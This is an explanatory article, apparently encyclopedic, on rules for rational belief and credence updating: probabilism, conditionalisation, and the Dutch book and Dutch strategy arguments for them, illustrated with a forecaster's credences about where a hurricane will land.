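# How Beliefs and Credences Should Change: Rules for Rational Updating and the Arguments for Them

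## States of belief and what it means to change them rationally

Rational belief change is a subject in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable opinion. Its central question is how a person's opinions should change in response to something new, such as a test result, a half-heard remark, or a newly noticed connection between familiar facts. Philosophers, logicians and statisticians have proposed exact rules for these changes, but they disagree about which rules are right and what could justify them. Some philosophers doubt that rationality governs change, and think it applies only to the opinions a person holds at each moment.

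The rules fall into two families because there are two common ways to describe an opinion. We can say whether a person believes something or not, or we can say how confident she is in it. Most of the mathematics uses degrees of confidence, but all-or-nothing belief is closer to how people talk, and both descriptions are still in use.

### Belief, disbelief and suspension

Philosophers usually call the object of an opinion a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence such as "the storm hit Florida" expresses. Formal work starts with a set of ways things might be, exactly one of which must hold, and treats a proposition as the set of those possibilities in which it is true. "And" then corresponds to the overlap of two sets, "or" to their union, and "not" to all the possibilities outside a set. One proposition entails another when every possibility in the first set is also in the second.

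This treatment is convenient but rather coarse. Two sentences that are true in exactly the same possibilities express the same proposition, even if seeing that they are equivalent would take someone a week of calculation. This causes problems later on, because people do learn things by calculating.

A person can take three coarse attitudes to a proposition: she can believe it (take it to be true), disbelieve it, or suspend judgement about it. Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, describes suspending judgement as "being effectively undecided". Not believing a proposition is therefore different from disbelieving it. Someone who has no idea whether it rained in Lisbon yesterday believes neither that it did nor that it didn't. Belief is usually called "full belief" when it might be confused with mere confidence.

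The three attitudes don't capture differences in confidence. Jackson believes that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but is far surer of the first. Confidence also varies where belief is missing. In the opening chapter of Pettigrew and Weisberg's *The Open Handbook of Formal Epistemology* (2019), Michael Titelbaum considers whether he will go in to his office the next day. It is summer and he has no classes to teach, so he doesn't yet believe that he will go, but he is more confident that he will than that he won't.

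### Credences

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, modelled as a number from 0 (greatest confidence that it is false) to 1 (greatest confidence that it is true). Jackson's examples are a credence of about 0.9999 in a claim of arithmetic and about 0.9 in a claim about sunshine.

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's degree of belief, or credence, as the rate at which she would bet, so that a credence of 0.9 differs from one of 0.8 in the bets she would accept. This definition is too simple. Some people bet erratically, so no single rate fits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* adds the case of a person who hates the anxiety of gambling and turns down even a cheap bet on something she is very confident about. Philosophers now tend to treat betting behaviour as one of several signs of a credence, and as something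 a credence makes reasonable, rather than as the credence itself.

Most of them also don't think that a credence of 0.9 in sunshine is a full belief with the content "the probability of sunshine is 0.9". As Titelbaum notes in the Pettigrew and Weisberg handbook, a small child can be surer of one thing than of another without having any concept of probability. On this view, the number describes the attitude and isn't part of its content. The section on moving between credence and belief covers the harder question of whether full belief is just high credence.

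An example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew is small enough to work through by hand. A forecaster knows that a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico will come ashore at one of four towns. Her credences are these:

| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Florida | Florida | Alabama | Mississippi |
| Credence | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

Later sections compare what she should think under each rule after receiving different kinds of news, some certain and some doubtful. The credences in the table are her prior, the credences she holds before an update. Her posterior is the set of credences she holds after it.

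### The probability rules

Four possibilities yield sixteen propositions, one for each set of towns (counting the set of all four and the empty set, which is a contradiction). If the forecaster's credences obey the rules of probability, the four numbers in the table determine the rest.

There are three rules, which the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out as axioms in 1933. The notation c(X) stands for a person's credence in the proposition X.

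1. No credence is negative: c(X) ≥ 0.
2. A proposition that is true in every possibility has credence 1.
3. If X and Y cannot both be true, then c(X or Y) = c(X) + c(Y).

By the third rule her credence that the storm hits Florida is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. Several familiar constraints follow from the three together. The credence in a proposition and the credence in its negation sum to 1, so she gives 0.20 to landfall outside Florida. If one proposition entails another, the second deserves at least as much credence as the first; she can't reasonably be surer of Pensacola than of Florida. And where two propositions overlap, the overlap has to come off once to avoid counting it twice:

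c(X or Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X and Y).

If X is "Florida" and Y is "Pensacola or Mobile", the formula gives 0.80 + 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.95, which matches her credence in everything except Biloxi.

Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey these rules. The best-known argument for it is about betting. Suppose the forecaster had a credence of 0.75 in Florida and 0.30 in "not Florida", which sum to more than 1, and that her credences fix what she will pay for a bet. She would pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the storm hits Florida, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $105, and exactly one will pay $100, so she loses $5 wherever the storm goes. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Critics of the argument object that losing money is a practical misfortune, not a fault in someone's opinions. That objection has led some defenders of probabilism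 to argue from accuracy instead. They show that for any set of credences that breaks the rules, there is another set that is closer to the truth in every possibility.

Probabilism permits very different starting credences. A rival forecaster who gives each town 25% also satisfies it, and so does one who gives Biloxi 97% and the other three towns 1% each. Subjective Bayesians accept this and hold that any coherent starting credences will do. Objective Bayesians want further limits, for instance that a person should spread her credence evenly unless she has a reason not to. In its standard form, probabilism also requires a thinker to have an exact credence for every proposition under consideration and to be certain of every logical truth. No human being does this, but defenders of probabilism reply that an ideal can be worth approaching even if nobody reaches it.

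### Conditional credences and partitions

People also hold opinions on a supposition. Asked where in Florida the storm would land, if it landed in Florida, the forecaster can answer without having heard any news. Her answer expresses a conditional credence: her credence in one proposition given another, written c(X | Y). To find it, she adds Y to what she takes for granted, only for the moment, and judges X in that light. The usual formula is a ratio:

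c(X | Y) = c(X and Y) / c(Y), provided that c(Y) is greater than 0.

Her credence in Panama City given Florida is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Her credence in Mobile given "not Florida" is 0.15 / 0.20, which also happens to be 0.75. The proviso matters because if her credence in Florida were zero, the formula would involve dividing by zero. Some philosophers take the formula to define conditional credence. Others take conditional credence to be an attitude in its own right and read the formula as a rule that a rational person's attitudes will satisfy.

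A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one must be true. The four towns form a partition, and "Florida" and "not Florida" form a coarser one. The members of a partition are its cells, and a probabilistic thinker's credences in the cells always sum to 1. She can calculate her credence in any proposition X by multiplying her credence in X given each cell by her credence in that cell, then adding the results. For example, the forecaster's credence in "Pensacola or Mobile" is 0.25 given "Florida" and 0.75 given "not Florida", so her overall credence is 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.35, which agrees with the table.

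### What the probability rules leave open

Suppose the forecaster now hears from a friend on the coast that the storm has hit Florida, and becomes certain of it. What should she think about the two Florida towns?

Once she is certain of Florida, the probability rules fix her credences in Mobile and Biloxi at 0 and require her credences in Panama City and Pensacola to sum to 1. Any split between those two is allowed, including 70% and 30% or 1% and 99%. The obvious split is 75% for Panama City and 25% for Pensacola, since those were her credences given Florida all along, but nothing so far requires it. The 75% is a ratio of two credences she held before the phone rang, and the rules don't connect her old credences to her new ones, so she could replace all her opinions every morning and still be coherent every day.

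In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the probability rules relate only the credences a person holds at one time. A claim about how she should learn needs a further assumption linking her credences at different times, which Hacking called the dynamic assumption. Many writers had relied on it without noticing that it was a separate assumption. The word "given" makes this mistake easy, because "her credence given Florida" sounds like "her credence once she has been given the news". The first is a credence she has today under a supposition, while the second is one she may or may not come to have tomorrow. Conditionalisation, the subject of the next section, is the rule that the second should match the first, and a person who accepts probabilism still needs a reason to accept this rule.

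A synchronic norm is a requirement on the states a thinker has at one time, and probabilism is the standard example. A diachronic norm is a requirement on how a thinker's states at different times are related. The distinction applies to full beliefs as well as credences. In *Ranking Theory*, Huber separates how an ideal thinker should organise her beliefs at a given moment from how she should revise them when she receives new information. The ordinary betting argument for probabilism is purely synchronic. It applies to someone whose betting prices today conflict with each other, but not to someone whose prices today conflict only with last week's.

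### A rational state and a rational change

It is tempting to think that if a person starts with reasonable opinions and ends with reasonable opinions, nothing can have gone wrong in between. A case from Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tells against this. His version uses letters, but it fits the hurricane well enough. Two people both believe these three things:

- Mobile's airport is open.
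- If the storm hit Mobile, the airport is not open.
- If the storm did not hit Mobile, the airport is open.

Both then come to believe that the storm did not hit Mobile. The first person reasons from the first two beliefs: a hit would have closed the airport, the airport is open, so there was no hit. That is a valid inference, which logicians call modus tollens. The second person uses the first and third beliefs instead. If there was no hit the airport is open, and it is open, so there was no hit. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. (By the same pattern one could argue that anything with four legs is a dog, since dogs have four legs.)

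The two people start with the same beliefs and end with the same beliefs, but only the first gets there by good reasoning. Hlobil concludes that some norms apply to the transition itself, and that comparing the earlier beliefs with the later ones would not reveal the fault. The case is persuasive, but an opponent can answer that the two people do differ at the end, because the second person's new belief rests on a bad argument. The section on reasoning returns to this dispute.

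Norms for transitions, if there are any, may also have a different force from norms for states. In *Synchronic requirements and diachronic permissions* (2015), John Broome suggests that rationality places requirements on a person's attitudes at a time but gives only permissions for reasoning. The distinction is somewhat intuitive. Someone who believes both that the airport is open and that it is closed has already gone wrong, but someone who could infer that Mobile escaped, and is busy making lunch, does nothing wrong by leaving the inference for later.

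### How the subject developed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the core ideas about credence back to Thomas Bayes's essay of 1763, but the modern philosophical debate begins with the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In 1926, Ramsey treated degrees of belief as measurable through people's choices and argued that they should fit the laws of probability. He also remarked that people often think they perceive or remember something without being sure of it. Richard Jeffrey built on that remark in a 1965 book. He later summed up his case in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, arguing that people often cannot formulate any sentence that captures what experience has taught them, so a rule that works only for certainties is not enough. David Lewis wrote *Why conditionalize?*, the best-known defence of the rule for certainties, as a course handout in 1972. He assumed that the argument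 was already well known, but then couldn't find it published anywhere. Paul Teller presented it in a 1973 article, with Lewis's permission and full acknowledgement. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of change for full beliefs, now called AGM after their initials. It describes how a body of beliefs should take in new information, including information that contradicts it.

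## Learning something for certain: conditionalisation

Conditionalisation is the standard rule for a person who becomes certain of something new. On learning E for certain, she should adopt as her new credences her old credences conditional on E:

c_new(X) = c_old(X | E), provided that c_old(E) is greater than 0.

Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, finds an early statement of the rule in Ramsey. Ramsey wrote that after observing a fact p, his degree of belief in q should equal his earlier degree of belief in q given p.

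E has to be everything she learns. If the forecaster hears that the storm hit Florida and that her friend's street in Pensacola is dry, she should conditionalise on both.

### Running the rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the rule into three steps:

1. Set the credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero.
2. Multiply the remaining credences by a common factor, chosen so that they sum to 1.
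3. Find the new credence in any other proposition by adding up the possibilities in which it is true.

In the hurricane case, the friend's news is "Florida", which rules out Mobile and Biloxi. The two Florida towns have a combined credence of 80%, so the factor is 1/0.80, or 1.25.

| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| After step 1 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
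| After step 2 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Step 3 then gives her credences in the other propositions. "Pensacola or Mobile", for instance, falls from 35% to 25%.

If the friend had said "not Florida", the factor would have been 1/0.20, or 5, and Mobile would have risen from 15% to 75%. More surprising news has a larger effect because it leaves less credence, which must be scaled up more to total 1. In general, if a hypothesis H entails E, learning E takes the credence in H from c(H) to c(H)/c(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this effect of surprise to explain why physicists were so impressed in 1919, when observers at a solar eclipse saw the Sun bend starlight. General relativity entailed the effect, and few people had expected it.

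Learning nothing counts as learning a trivial truth, one that holds in every possibility. No credence drops to zero, and each is multiplied by a factor of 1, so none changes. On this reading, a person may not revise her credences overnight for no reason.

### Why the ratios stay the same

The forecaster was three times as confident in Panama City as in Pensacola before the call, and she still is afterwards. The ratio between her credences in any two possibilities that the first step doesn't rule out stays the same, because the second step multiplies both credences by the same number.

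This seems right because "Florida" is true whichever of the two towns the storm hit, so the news gives her no reason to change how likely she thinks one is compared with the other. A forecaster who moved to 50% for each would be shifting confidence towards Pensacola because of a remark that doesn't favour either town.

Conditionalisation leaves credences conditional on the evidence unchanged, a condition called rigidity. The forecaster's credence in Panama City given Florida, for example, is 0.75 both before and after the call. For anyone who obeys the probability rules, certainty in E together with rigidity amounts to conditionalisation. Once her credence in E is 1, her credence in X equals her credence in X given E, which by rigidity is the same as it was before the update.

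Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, thinks that rigidity is sometimes a mistake. A proposition such as "Florida" can be true in more than one way, here by landfall at Panama City or at Pensacola, and when we learn that it is true we may also change our minds about how. Yablo's rule, "active conditioning", lets the division of credence between the ways change too. Suppose the friend lives in Pensacola and is shouting over the wind. The forecaster should clearly become more confident in Pensacola. A defender of the ordinary rule will answer that the forecaster learned more than "Florida", and should conditionalise on the shouting too. This answer works here, but only because "she was shouting over the wind" is a proposition the forecaster can state and have a prior credence in.

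### Behaviour, plans and dispositions

So far the rule has concerned what a person actually does when she learns something. Pettigrew distinguishes this version from two others. The first concerns the update plan she endorses, which specifies the credences to adopt for each thing she might learn. For every possible piece of evidence to which she gives positive credence, the plan should specify her present credences conditional on that evidence. The second applies the same requirement to her dispositions, meaning how she would in fact respond to each piece of evidence.

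A person's plan, disposition and actual behaviour can differ. Suppose the forecaster plans to conditionalise whatever her friend says. But she grew up in Biloxi, and if she heard that the storm had missed Florida, she would panic and become 90% confident that it had hit her home town. Her friend in fact says "Florida", and she calmly moves to 75% and 25%. Her plan and behaviour were fine, but her disposition was faulty even before the call.

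This matters for the dispute over whether rationality governs changes of mind. A person has her plans and dispositions at a single time, so the versions of conditionalisation about plans and dispositions are synchronic norms, and someone who rejects all diachronic norms can still accept them. The usual arguments for conditionalisation, based on betting, good decisions and accuracy, also bear most directly on plans and dispositions. Extending these arguments to behaviour takes further premises, such as that a rational person makes a plan before the evidence comes in and then sticks to it. Philosophers have denied both that she must make such a plan and that she must stick to it.

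Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that conditionalising is a good disposition but a bad plan. We normally judge a plan by how things would turn out if we carried it out. In one of her examples, she is choosing her son a pet from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander, and she wants you to be right about which it is. If you believe the pet is red, she will buy the red salamander. If you believe it is spotted, she will buy the spotted one, and if you stay neutral, she will toss a coin. You then learn that the pet is a salamander. Conditionalising leaves you at 50% for each salamander, which seems the reasonable response. But a plan to become certain that the pet is red would make you right every time, so judged by its results it is the better plan.

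Horowitz thinks dispositions are easier to judge from the outside. She imagines two people, Connie and Donnie, who both think that the pet is almost certainly green if it is a lizard. If they learn that it is a lizard, Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green, while Donnie is disposed to become confident that it is blue. Donnie's response is inaccurate by the standard of his own beliefs, and we can see this without asking how any plan would turn out.

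The salamander example is unusual because the belief makes itself true. Horowitz also discusses a more ordinary case, in which a pilot correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Paris. She then notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her reasoning. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has, so if she conditionalises she stays confident. Miriam Schoenfield, whose argument Horowitz takes up, replies that the plan that would be best if followed may not be the best one to make. A pilot who tries to conditionalise while short of oxygen may well make mistakes, so she might do better with a cruder plan to suspend judgement about any calculation she does at that altitude.

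### False news, and what causes the change

The friend on the phone could be wrong. Whether conditionalisation then applies depends on how the rule is worded, and Rescorla points out that writers have worded it in two ways without much noticing the difference. Factive versions use words like "learns" or "observes", which imply that E is true. Non-factive versions require only that the person has become certain of E. A forecaster might hear "Florida" and become certain of it when the storm really hit Mobile. If she then splits her credence evenly between the two Florida towns, she breaks the non-factive rule, but the factive rule doesn't apply to her because E is false.

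Rescorla prefers the non-factive version because people are often certain of things that are false, and we want to know how they should reason from that certainty. Scientists and statisticians routinely conditionalise on instrument readings and carbon dates, any of which might be wrong.

He also argues that nearly every formulation leaves out something about causes. Suppose someone glimpses a vase in dim light. Beforehand she gave 25% to blue, 25% to green and 50% to some other colour. Afterwards she is 99% confident of green and 1% confident of blue. The strongest proposition of which she has become certain is "blue or green", so many versions of the rule would have her conditionalise on that. But this would give her 50% confidence in each of the two colours, losing most of what she learned from the glimpse. It would also distort other credences. Her credence that the vase is green and a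 fair coin has landed heads ought to be about 49.5%, but conditionalising on "blue or green" would make it 25%.

According to Rescorla, her new certainty caused only part of the change, because the glimpse also directly shifted her confidence from blue to green. He therefore restricts the rule to cases in which the new certainty "mediates" the change, meaning roughly that it causes all the other changes in the person's credences.

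Jeffrey had suggested a simpler restriction, applying the rule only where credences conditional on E stay the same. Rescorla replies that this makes the rule empty. Certainty in E and unchanged conditional credences already guarantee the conditionalised result, so nobody with coherent credences could break the restricted rule.

The causal version has a drawback too, because it needs a fairly selective view of what counts as a cause. If steady blood flow to the brain counts as a cause of someone's new credences, then no change in credence ever comes wholly from a new certainty. Rescorla accepts this, and relies on theories of causation that treat such things as background conditions. Still, he seems right that phrases like "all she learned was E" already imply a causal claim.

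### Three assumptions about evidence

The standard arguments for conditionalisation assume three things about the learning situation:

- The evidence is a proposition that the person comes to hold with certainty.
- The propositions she might learn form a partition, so exactly one of them is true.
- She had a prior opinion about each of them.

The phone call fits all three assumptions. So does stepping on a digital bathroom scale, or asking an expert a yes-or-no question. David Lewis assumed that every case of learning fits them, but other philosophers deny that all three always hold.

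Someone who half-hears a remark may not become certain of anything, and Jeffrey conditioning is meant for such cases. The partition assumption fails if the friend might say either "Florida" or "somewhere east of Biloxi", since both are true if the storm hit Pensacola. A plan that specified which credences to adopt if each report was true would then specify two sets at once. The storm might also come ashore at a town the forecaster had never considered, leaving her with no prior opinion to update.

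### The order of learning does not matter

Suppose the forecaster learns E and later learns F. After the first update her credence in X is c(X | E). The second update divides her new credence in "X and F" by her new credence in F:

c(X and F | E) / c(F | E) = c(X and E and F) / c(E and F).

The right-hand side is her original credence in X given both E and F. Swapping E and F doesn't change it, so she ends up with the same credences whichever she learns first, as long as her original credence in "E and F" was above zero.

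For example, she might learn "not Biloxi" and then "not Panama City". Her credences in Pensacola and Mobile become about 21% and 16% after the first piece of news, and about 57% and 43% after the second. If she learns them in the opposite order, her credences become 50% and 37.5% first, and then the same 57% and 43%.

She could also wait and conditionalise on both at once. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, considers a slow thinker who receives F before she has taken in E. If the rule required her to conditionalise on each piece of evidence as soon as possible, she would have to adopt two different sets of credences at the same time. Updating on "E and F" avoids this conflict, but some thinkers may be too limited to do even that. Meacham concludes that conditionalisation describes ideal performance, as norms for perfect chess do, and isn't meant to guide people with limited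 minds.

### Certainty is permanent

If E has credence 1, no credence lies outside it, so for any later evidence F the credence in "E and F" is just the credence in F. Therefore

c(E | F) = c(E and F) / c(F) = c(F) / c(F) = 1.

A person who changes her credences only by conditionalising can never stop being certain of something. For the same reason, a credence of zero stays at zero.

This is hard to accept when the certainty was misplaced. Suppose the friend rings back the next morning, apologises, and says that the storm hit Mobile. The forecaster can't conditionalise on "Mobile", because her credence in it is now zero. She can conditionalise on "my friend now says Mobile", but she will only conclude that her friend is wrong this time, and photographs of the wreckage in Mobile won't change her mind either.

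She could instead have become certain only of "my friend said Florida", which allows for the friend being mistaken. Rescorla doubts that this works as a general policy. People are arguably fallible even about their own experiences, and scientists reason from what their instruments show, seldom from how things seem to them. Jeffrey conditioning would have let her avoid becoming certain, but it can't remove a certainty she already has. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, lists error correction and the loss of evidence among the worries that have led several philosophers to propose a different rule. Roughly, a person keeps a fixed set of starting credences, the ur-priors, and at each moment conditionalises them on whatever evidence she has then. If "Florida" drops out of her evidence, she can lose her certainty too. This rule is also one way to handle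 forgetting, which ordinary conditionalisation cannot produce.

### Propositions with credence zero

The rule applies only when c(E) is greater than 0. Suppose a forecaster had credence 0 that the storm would hit Biloxi, and then learned that it had. Step 1 would reduce all her other credences to 0, and step 2 could not rescale them because no factor turns 0 into 1. So the rule would give her no new credences.

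Giving some positive credence to everything possible helps only until an agent first conditionalises, because step 1 gives credence zero to every possibility the evidence rules out. These zeros do no harm if the evidence was true, but if it was false, she may later need to learn something to which she now gives credence zero.

The remedy also fails when there are too many possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the chance that a carbon-14 atom will decay within 20 years, which could in principle be any number from 0 to 1. At most ten of these possibilities can have a credence of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. All the possibilities with positive credence therefore fit in a single list, which may be endless, but no such list includes every number from 0 to 1. Almost all the possible chances must have credence zero, even though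 any of them could be the true one.

Someone can have credence 0 in a proposition without ruling it out, and credence 1 without being quite certain of it. Meacham's example is an endless series of fair coin tosses. He says we should have credence 1 that at least one lands tails, but we shouldn't be certain of it.

Philosophers who treat conditional credence as an attitude in its own right can avoid the division by zero. On their view, a person can have a credence in X given E even if her credence in E is zero, and she can adopt it as her credence in X when she learns E. But her unconditional credences no longer determine what that conditional credence should be. All the possibilities within E had credence zero, so there are no ratios between them to preserve.

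## The betting argument for conditionalisation

The betting argument for probabilism relied on Dutch books, sets of acceptable bets that together guarantee a loss. De Finetti called credences that expose someone to such a loss "incoherent" (*Dutch Book Arguments*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Lewis's argument for conditionalisation uses a Dutch strategy, which spreads bets over time, unlike an ordinary Dutch book, where the person makes them all at once. A bookie offers her some bets before she learns something and another bet afterwards. Each one seems fair to her when she accepts it, but she is bound to lose overall if she plans to update in any way other than by conditionalising.

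### How the strategy works

The forecaster is about to ask her friend whether the storm hit Florida. Conditionalising on "Florida" would give her credences of 75% for Panama City and 25% for Pensacola. Suppose she plans to adopt 70% and 30% instead, and a bookie knows her plan but knows nothing about the storm that she doesn't.

1. Before the call, the bookie sells her a conditional ticket on Panama City for 75 cents. It pays $1 if the storm hit Panama City and nothing if it hit Pensacola. If the storm missed Florida, the bet is off and she gets her 75 cents back. The price seems fair to her because her credence in Panama City given Florida is 75%.
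2. Also before the call, they make a side bet on Florida. She wins 1 cent if the storm hit Florida and loses 4 cents if it didn't. This is fair too, since 0.80 × 1 = 0.20 × 4.
3. If the friend says "Florida", the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for 70 cents. Her credence in Panama City is now 70%, so she accepts. If the friend says "not Florida", the bookie makes no further offer.

Her winnings and losses, in cents, are:

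| | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile or Biloxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket, bought for 75 | +25 | −75 | 0 |
| Same ticket, sold for 70 | −30 | +70 | no sale |
| Side bet on Florida | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| Total | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Buying at 75 cents and selling at 70 costs her 5 cents if the storm hit Florida and nothing if it missed. The side bet spreads that loss so that she loses the same amount either way.

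The recipe works for any X and E. Write c_E(X) for the credence in X that she plans to have on learning E, and let d be the gap between the right credence and the planned one:

d = c(X | E) − c_E(X).

For a $1 ticket, buying and selling back loses her d if E is true. The side bet pays her d × (1 − c(E)) if E is true and costs her d × c(E) if it is false. Either way she ends up losing

d × c(E),

which in the forecaster's case is 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 cents. If the planned credence is too high instead of too low, the bookie takes the other side of every bet.

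De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, give an example of a natural mistake. Someone has a credence of 80% in E and 40% in "X and E", so her credence in X given E is 50%. She forgets to scale up the 40% and plans to keep it as her credence in X after learning E. Her sure loss is the difference between 50% and 40% multiplied by her credence in E, which is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8 cents.

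The argument also works with ordinary bets. Instead of the conditional ticket, the forecaster could buy two others, paying 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the storm hit Panama City and 15 cents for a ticket worth 75 cents if it missed Florida. She might not accept a fair bet, since it leaves her indifferent, but the bookie could make each of the three bets a cent better for her and still profit.

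The bookie needs to know her plan. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that reasonable people can end up with losing sets of bets. Suppose the forecaster pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on Panama City, hears that the storm has turned west, and drops to 40%. She may then pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket against Panama City. She has spent $1.20 on two tickets that will pay $1 between them, yet she has done nothing wrong. Nobody could have arranged this in advance, because the news might have raised her confidence instead, and a Dutch strategy has to cover everything she might learn.

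### Why conditionalisers are safe

The argument also needs the converse theorem that nobody can run a Dutch strategy against a person who plans to conditionalise, because if a bookie could exploit every plan, being exploitable would be no objection to any of them. Gallow credits this theorem to the philosopher Brian Skyrms.

Any bet that the bookie might offer after she learns E has the same payoffs as a bet made now that is called off if E is false. If she plans to conditionalise, she values the two in the same way, because the credences she plans to have after learning E are her present credences conditional on E. So every bet she would accept, early or late, has an expected value of at least zero by her present credences. (The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by her credence in each.) The expected value of the whole set is then also at least zero.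 But a set of bets that lost money in every possibility would have a negative expected value, so she can't have accepted one.

Both theorems assume that the things she might learn form a partition and that she will learn whichever one is true.

### What the loss reveals

Few philosophers worry about actually losing money to bookies. Lewis took the loss to be a symptom of a contradiction, in which a person assigns two different values to the same transaction. Here the transaction is buying a ticket on Panama City that counts only if the storm hit Florida. The forecaster's present credences make it worth 75 cents, and her plan makes it worth 70 cents.

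Christensen, in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs* (1991), doubted that this is a fault when the two values belong to different times. Two people can jointly lose money in the same way. The forecaster gives Florida 80%, while her rival, who gives each town 25%, gives it 50%. A bookie can buy a $1 ticket on Florida from the rival for 50 cents, sell one to the forecaster for 80 cents, and keep 30 cents wherever the storm goes. We conclude only that the two disagree, not that either is irrational. It isn't obvious why a disagreement between the forecaster on Monday and the forecaster on Tuesday is any worse.

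Skyrms and Brad Armendt reply that the conflict exists entirely on Monday, when the forecaster already has both her credences and her plan. In their view, the plan also sets her price for conditional bets. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that someone can have such a plan without the corresponding betting prices. Christensen might be built so that he would become confident of a friend's success on hearing that the friend was trying to quit smoking, even though he has no inclination to bet on it now. Or a superior being might offer someone eternal bliss for coming to believe that pigs can fly. She could sensibly commit herself to acquiring the belief, perhaps with drugs, without wanting to bet that pigs can fly.

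Christensen therefore suggests a different link between credences and bets. A credence "sanctions" a bet when it makes it reasonable to regard the bet as fair, other things being equal. Credences can sanction bets even for someone who hates gambling or has no preferences at all. If someone's credences sanction a set of bets that is bound to lose, that is a sign that the credences themselves are defective. Philosophers call this reading "depragmatised" because it doesn't depend on anyone losing money.

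He then extends the idea to plans that a person endorses for purely epistemic reasons. Suppose the forecaster thinks 70% is the reasonable credence in Panama City for someone who has just learned "Florida" and nothing else. Her plan then seems to sanction selling the conditional ticket today for 70 cents, while her current credences sanction buying it for 75 cents. The bookie can make both trades today instead of waiting for the phone call, so the Dutch strategy becomes an ordinary Dutch book.

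This version also removes a weakness. In the original strategy, if the storm hits Panama City and the phone line is down, the bookie never buys the ticket back and she finishes 26 cents ahead. If she makes all the bets at once, she loses 4 cents whether or not the call gets through.

Christensen still finds it less convincing than the Dutch book argument for probabilism. He isn't sure exactly what "purely epistemic" endorsement is, and calling a plan "inconsistent" with a credence stretches the word. He also tries replacing the plan with a belief about the plan. Her credence in Panama City is 70% conditional on her learning just "Florida" and her plan then prescribing 70%. The conflict is now between two of her credences, but the argument again has to assume that she will learn "Florida" if and only if it is true.

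Each repair to the argument has a drawback, but its basic criticism of people who don't conditionalise seems fair. Suppose someone thinks it 75% likely that the storm hit Panama City, on the supposition that it hit Florida, but also thinks 70% would be the right credence if they learned only that it hit Florida. That person needs to explain the difference.

A similar betting argument appears to support the reflection principle, which says that people should defer to their own future credences, even if they expect to be drunk when they hold them. *Clever bookies* is one of several works that treat this argument and the one for conditionalisation together, but *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) separates them, arguing that people who violate reflection don't face a true sure loss.

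### Refusing the bets, or having no plan

The forecaster knows her own plan as well as the bookie does. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a sophisticated person would therefore foresee the bookie's strategy and refuse the early bets, which would save the forecaster 4 cents.

This reply is weaker against Lewis's argument. The bettor would be refusing a ticket at exactly the price she thinks it is worth, because she expects to sell it later for too little. But if she thinks 70 cents would be too little even after she has learned "Florida", she already disagrees with her own plan.

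Having no plan is a better defence. Before the call, the bookie has to decide whether to sell her the conditional ticket or buy it from her, and the right choice depends on whether her later credence will be too low or too high. If she hasn't settled how she will respond, the bookie can only guess. Some plans that leave the response to chance are also safe, as the next section explains. De Bona and Staffel add that a person who plans to conditionalise and then fails to is also immune, since the bookie had no reason to expect the failure.

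So the argument supports the claim that if you have a definite plan, it should be to conditionalise. It doesn't show that you must make a plan, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen denied, or that you must keep to it. Pettigrew, in *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization*, defends conditionalisation only as a norm for plans and agrees with van Fraassen that people may change their minds. Someone might decide, for instance, that her earlier credences gave too little weight to how well a hypothesis would explain the facts. Her new credences may then differ from the ones conditionalising would have given her, and Pettigrew sees nothing irrational in that.

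### Relaxing the assumptions about evidence

The side bet in the original strategy is a bet on E, so the forecaster needs a credence in E. She may not have one if, for example, she responds to something in her friend's voice that she has no words for. Pettigrew's geometrical proof covers this case. It shows that a person is exploitable unless her plan looks as if she had assigned credences to the possible pieces of evidence and then conditionalised on whichever one arrived.

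It follows that her present credence in any proposition must be a weighted average of the credences she might move to, so she can't plan to become more confident of something regardless of what she learns. If she planned to raise her credence in Panama City above 60% however her friend sounded, the bookie could buy a ticket from her for 60 cents before the call and sell it back to her for more afterwards.

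But conditionalising can require such a plan when the things she might learn overlap. Gallow imagines a psychologist's experiment with a hidden object that is either a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Suppose a participant gives each possibility a credence of one third. She will go into a room that is either lit, so that she can see the object's colour but not its shape, or dark, so that she can only feel its shape. A truthful friend tells her beforehand that she will learn either that it is green or that it is spherical. This doesn't rule out any of the three possibilities.

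If she conditionalises, her credence in a green sphere rises from one third to one half whether she learns "green" or "spherical". A bookie can therefore buy from her, for 33 cents before she enters, a ticket that pays $1 if the object is a green sphere, and sell it back to her for 50 cents afterwards. She loses 17 cents whatever the object is. She would have been safe if she had planned to stay at one third in either case, so not every plan is at fault.

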